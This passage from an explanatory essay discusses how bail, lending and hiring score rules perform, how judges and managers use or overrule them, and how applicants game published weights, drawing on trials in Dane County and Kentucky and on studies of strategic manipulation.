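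Because the formula is fixed, the records give little evidence about alternatives to the other parts of the assessment. The scores for missing court and for new arrests have six levels each, and many combinations of record and score never occur. For instance, no defendant with a pending charge gets the lowest score for missing court. Data were also sparse for the table that turns these scores into bail recommendations. Among the 1,544 defendants it covered, only three with a new-arrest score of 3 got a recommendation of cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no reliable grounds for changing any of these parts, but they stress that this doesn't make the existing rules good.

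Minimax regret, a less cautious criterion, can give a different answer. Suppose the existing rule is worth 50 on some scale and an alternative is worth somewhere between 45 and 80. The worst-case method keeps the existing rule, because 45 is less than 50. Minimax regret instead minimises the most an institution could lose by choosing wrongly. Keeping the existing rule could forgo as much as 30, while switching could lose at most 5, so this criterion favours the alternative.

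The weights given to different harms matter just as much. In a survey that Ben-Michael and colleagues cite, half of the respondents rated being the victim of an assault as equivalent to between five days and six months in detention. An assault would then be between a sixth and six times as harmful as a month's detention, and any ratio in that range would support changing the flag. But a flag probably harms a defendant less than a month in jail does, which would make the right ratio higher. When the researchers counted the harm from the judge's bail decisions instead of from the flag, the uncertainty was too great to support any change.

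An institution that expects to revise its rule can avoid much of this difficulty by making a few decisions at random. A lender could approve a random one in 20 of the applicants who fall just short of its cutoff, and count each of them as 20 people when it next trains the rule. If 2,000 people a year fall just short, the lender would make 100 extra loans. If 20 of those borrowers default at a cost of $5,000 each, the information costs $100,000, less the profit on the 80 loans that are repaid. A court could likewise release a few randomly chosen people whom its rule would only just detain, but it could hardly justify detaining anyone at random.

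## How deciders and applicants respond to the rule

A court's risk score is usually advice to a judge, who makes the decision. Employers often let managers hire people who score poorly on a test. In both cases, an accurate rule improves decisions only if the judge or manager uses it well. Applicants also respond to a published rule, because they can see what to change.

### Seeing the weights and using the advice

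In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear regression. Some saw a version with two features and others a version with eight, and within each group some saw the weights while others saw only the predictions. The two versions made the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

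People who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

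This probably happened because the extra detail distracted people from the odd apartment. When the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected errors better when they had first written down their own estimates. An employer could ask interviewers for a rating before showing them the score, and have software flag unusual applicants.

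These participants were members of the public, and most of the evidence about errors comes from one invented apartment. Every version of the model was linear, so the experiments tested the effect of showing weights, not whether linear rules are easier to use than flexible models. An auditor with a week to study the weights might still notice that the model gives too much weight to bathrooms.

Yacoby and colleagues tried a different kind of transparency with eight judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment. For invented defendants, they showed each judge which single changes to the record would have led to a different recommendation. The information didn't change the judges' decisions, though a judge might reasonably trust a recommendation less if it depended on one old conviction. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones, and once they understood, they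 ignored the changes, saying that they had to decide about the actual defendant. Eight judges is a small sample, but their reactions were consistent, even after the researchers coached them on using the information.

### The Dane County trial

The best evidence on whether a readable score improves real decisions comes from the Dane County experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court official and the lawyers at a first hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after a two-year follow-up.

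The assessment moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. These were the decisions for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official saw the assessment | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Official didn't see it | 58% | 19% | 23% |

These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, which followed in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent of those without it. Missed court dates, new violence, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

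Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the assessment didn't distinguish risk well in this county, since defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave under lenient conditions but not under stricter ones. If the second explanation is right, a more accurate flexible model would also have achieved little, because bail decisions hardly affected how defendants behaved.

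Decisions can become more accurate without changing outcomes, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The records can't show the first kind of mistake because of selective labels.

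Random assignment lets researchers measure the *change* in these mistakes. Suppose each half of a trial has 100 defendants. Without the score, the judge gives 70 of them signature bonds, and 55 appear in court while 15 don't. With the score, the judge again gives 70 signature bonds, but 58 people appear and 12 don't. Because defendants were assigned at random, each half should contain about the same number of people who would appear on a signature bond. Three more of them got one in the second half, so three fewer faced unnecessary bail. The score therefore prevented about six mistakes: three cases of unnecessary bail and three signature bonds for people who wouldn't appear.

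In the real data, seeing the score's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70 to 75.5 percent of cases but did not significantly change the judge's error rate. These are interim data from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, all heard by a single judge.

The researchers also estimated that the court would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail if it had followed every recommendation. This is partly due to the framework's cutoff, which led it to recommend cash bail for 36 percent of the defendants whose assessment the judge didn't see, while the judge imposed it on 25 percent. A rule with a more lenient cutoff might have compared better with the judge's decisions, as Jung and colleagues' two-feature rule did with those of judges elsewhere.

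Whether the judge or the framework did better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In their 2024 draft, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that, on new violence, the judge did better if a violent offence is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary cash bail. Many people would put the ratio much higher, and at those ratios the data don't show which did better.

The draft also tested Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, using the information behind the assessment. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too. Nobody had trained it on the county's outcomes, so this is weak evidence about flexible models built for the task.

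Average effects can hide differences between groups. In an early analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues found some signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would assess every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, without waiting for the trial's results. The final report came four years later. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second, later trial in Utah to improve the assessment. The Utah data include all the information that the judges had, so hidden reasons for their decisions are less of a problem.

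### Why judges and managers overrule scores

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

Albright studied Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations attached to scores changed but the predictions shown to judges did not. The recommendations affected judges' decisions separately from the scores. A court should therefore design the table that turns scores into recommendations as carefully as it chooses the points that make up the score.

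Judges also have reasons to be stricter than a score suggests. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Roadblock to Reform*, point out that 29 states elect their trial judges, who may lose their jobs if voters think they are soft on crime. Voters can blame a judge when someone the judge released commits a crime, but they rarely learn that a detained person would have caused no trouble.

Some departures from a score reflect values that the score leaves out. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. The judges may have thought young people less blameworthy, which is a moral judgement rather than a mistaken prediction. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that race, marital status and employment also predicted departures from the advice in that study.

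Other departures are mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 percent did better. According to *Man and machine*, the researchers looked for the reason in case reports, which contained facts such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances. Adding these facts to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. The less successful judges were also much more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although this hardly predicts misconduct.

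A ban on overruling the algorithm would therefore improve most of these judges' decisions but lose what the best judges add. A court could instead track how each judge's overrulings turn out, though it would need many cases per judge. Feedback might help judges. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people get better at recognising reliable information when they learn the right answer after each case. Bail judges, however, can learn the right answer only for the people they release.

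Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a hiring test for low-skilled service jobs, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). Managers could still choose a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 15 percent longer. But among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test made hires who left sooner. These firms would probably have done better to limit exceptions. The result may not carry over to jobs where interviews better predict performance.

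Some professionals don't use the predictions they are given. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders software that predicted sentences more accurately than they could. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentencing. Some distrusted a prediction that left out facts they knew about the case. A short score would be easier to read, but it leaves out even more facts, so it wouldn't have met that objection. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes similar resistance among Pennsylvania judges, who found a sentencing risk tool unhelpful and carried on as before.

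### What applicants change when they know the weights

A published rule gives applicants a reason to improve the features it scores, but doing so doesn't always make them better applicants. Suppose a lender scores people on their savings and their record of paying bills on time. Someone who starts keeping a budget improves both features and becomes more likely to repay. Someone who borrows from a relative the day before applying also shows higher savings, but is no more likely to repay.

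This kind of manipulation makes the feature less informative. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants with savings would repay a loan, compared with 60 of 100 without savings. The lender publishes a rule that approves only people with savings, and 50 of the applicants without savings borrow enough money elsewhere to qualify. If 60 percent of these 50 repay, the lender approves 150 people, of whom 90 + 30 = 120 repay. The default rate among approved applicants rises from 10 to 20 percent.

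The lender could retrain the rule on the new data, but applicants would then respond to the new weights. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight proposed a way to account for these responses in advance. The institution estimates how hard each feature is to change, predicts how people will respond to any set of weights, and chooses the weights that will predict best after people respond. Features that are easy to fake usually get less weight.

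They tested this in Kenya with a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones. They first paid people to change certain behaviours, such as the number of calls they made, to learn how hard each was to change. They then offered rewards based on linear rules meant to identify, for example, people with high incomes. When participants knew the weights, the rules designed to account for manipulation predicted better than ordinary ones. The rewards were small, and people would probably go to more trouble for a loan or a job.

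### Rewarding the right kind of effort

A lender might also want its rule to encourage people to become better borrowers. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when a rule can do this. Suppose applicants can spend their time in three ways, with these effects on their features:

| One hour spent on | Savings | Payment record |
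|---|---|---|
| Keeping a budget | +1 | +1 |
| Borrowing money to show as savings | +3 | 0 |
| Paying only the bills that the lender checks | 0 | +1.25 |

If the payment record and savings each have a weight of 1, an hour of budgeting adds 2 points to the score and an hour of arranging loans from relatives adds 3, so people will borrow. If the payment record has a weight of 3 instead, an hour of budgeting adds 4 points, borrowing adds 3 and selective payment adds 3.75. Budgeting is then the best use of an applicant's time, as it is for any payment weight between two and four times the savings weight.

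Now suppose selective payment adds 2 to the payment record per hour. An applicant could spend 20 minutes borrowing and 30 minutes on selective payment, gain as much on both features as from an hour of budgeting, and use the remaining 10 minutes to raise either feature further. No rule that rewards better features, however complicated, can make budgeting the best choice here.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this reasoning holds in general. If some rule that rewards better features can encourage a chosen pattern of effort, a linear rule can too. As long as applicants cannot get the same features with less effort, some set of weights makes the chosen pattern their best option. A lender therefore does not need a flexible model to encourage budgeting.

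But the theorem doesn't show that the weights that reward good effort also predict best. The lender must also know how effort changes the features, which differs between people. For an applicant with rich relatives, an hour of borrowing might add 6 to savings instead of 3. Budgeting would then be more attractive than borrowing only if the payment weight were more than five times the savings weight, and more attractive than selective payment only if it were less than four times, so no rule can make budgeting this applicant's best choice. The theorem also assumes that people always want a higher score. Under a rule with a cutoff, people already well above the cutoff, or too far below to reach it, have no reason to change anything.

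### Why secrecy is only a partial defence

An institution can make manipulation harder by hiding the weights, but people can still learn a rule by trial. If a lender tells applicants their scores, three well-chosen applications are enough to work out both weights and the constant in a two-feature linear rule. If it gives only a yes or no, someone can still find the savings level needed for approval by halving the range each time, which takes six applications for 64 possible levels. A flexible model takes longer to work out in full, but an applicant needs to find only one change that leads to approval.

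Secrecy about the rule lasts longest when people apply rarely and learn little from each result. Once it starts to fail, it favours people who can apply often, share what they learn or pay a consultant. It also keeps honest applicants from learning that keeping a budget would help them, and makes it harder for anyone to contest an error.

The case for keeping a rule secret is weakest in bail, because a defendant can't easily fake their age or erase a conviction. Lenders have more reason to worry about gaming, but they can often choose features that are harder to manipulate, such as average savings over six months instead of the balance on one day. In hiring, anyone can add a keyword to a CV, so an employer that publishes its rule should give more weight to evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work test.
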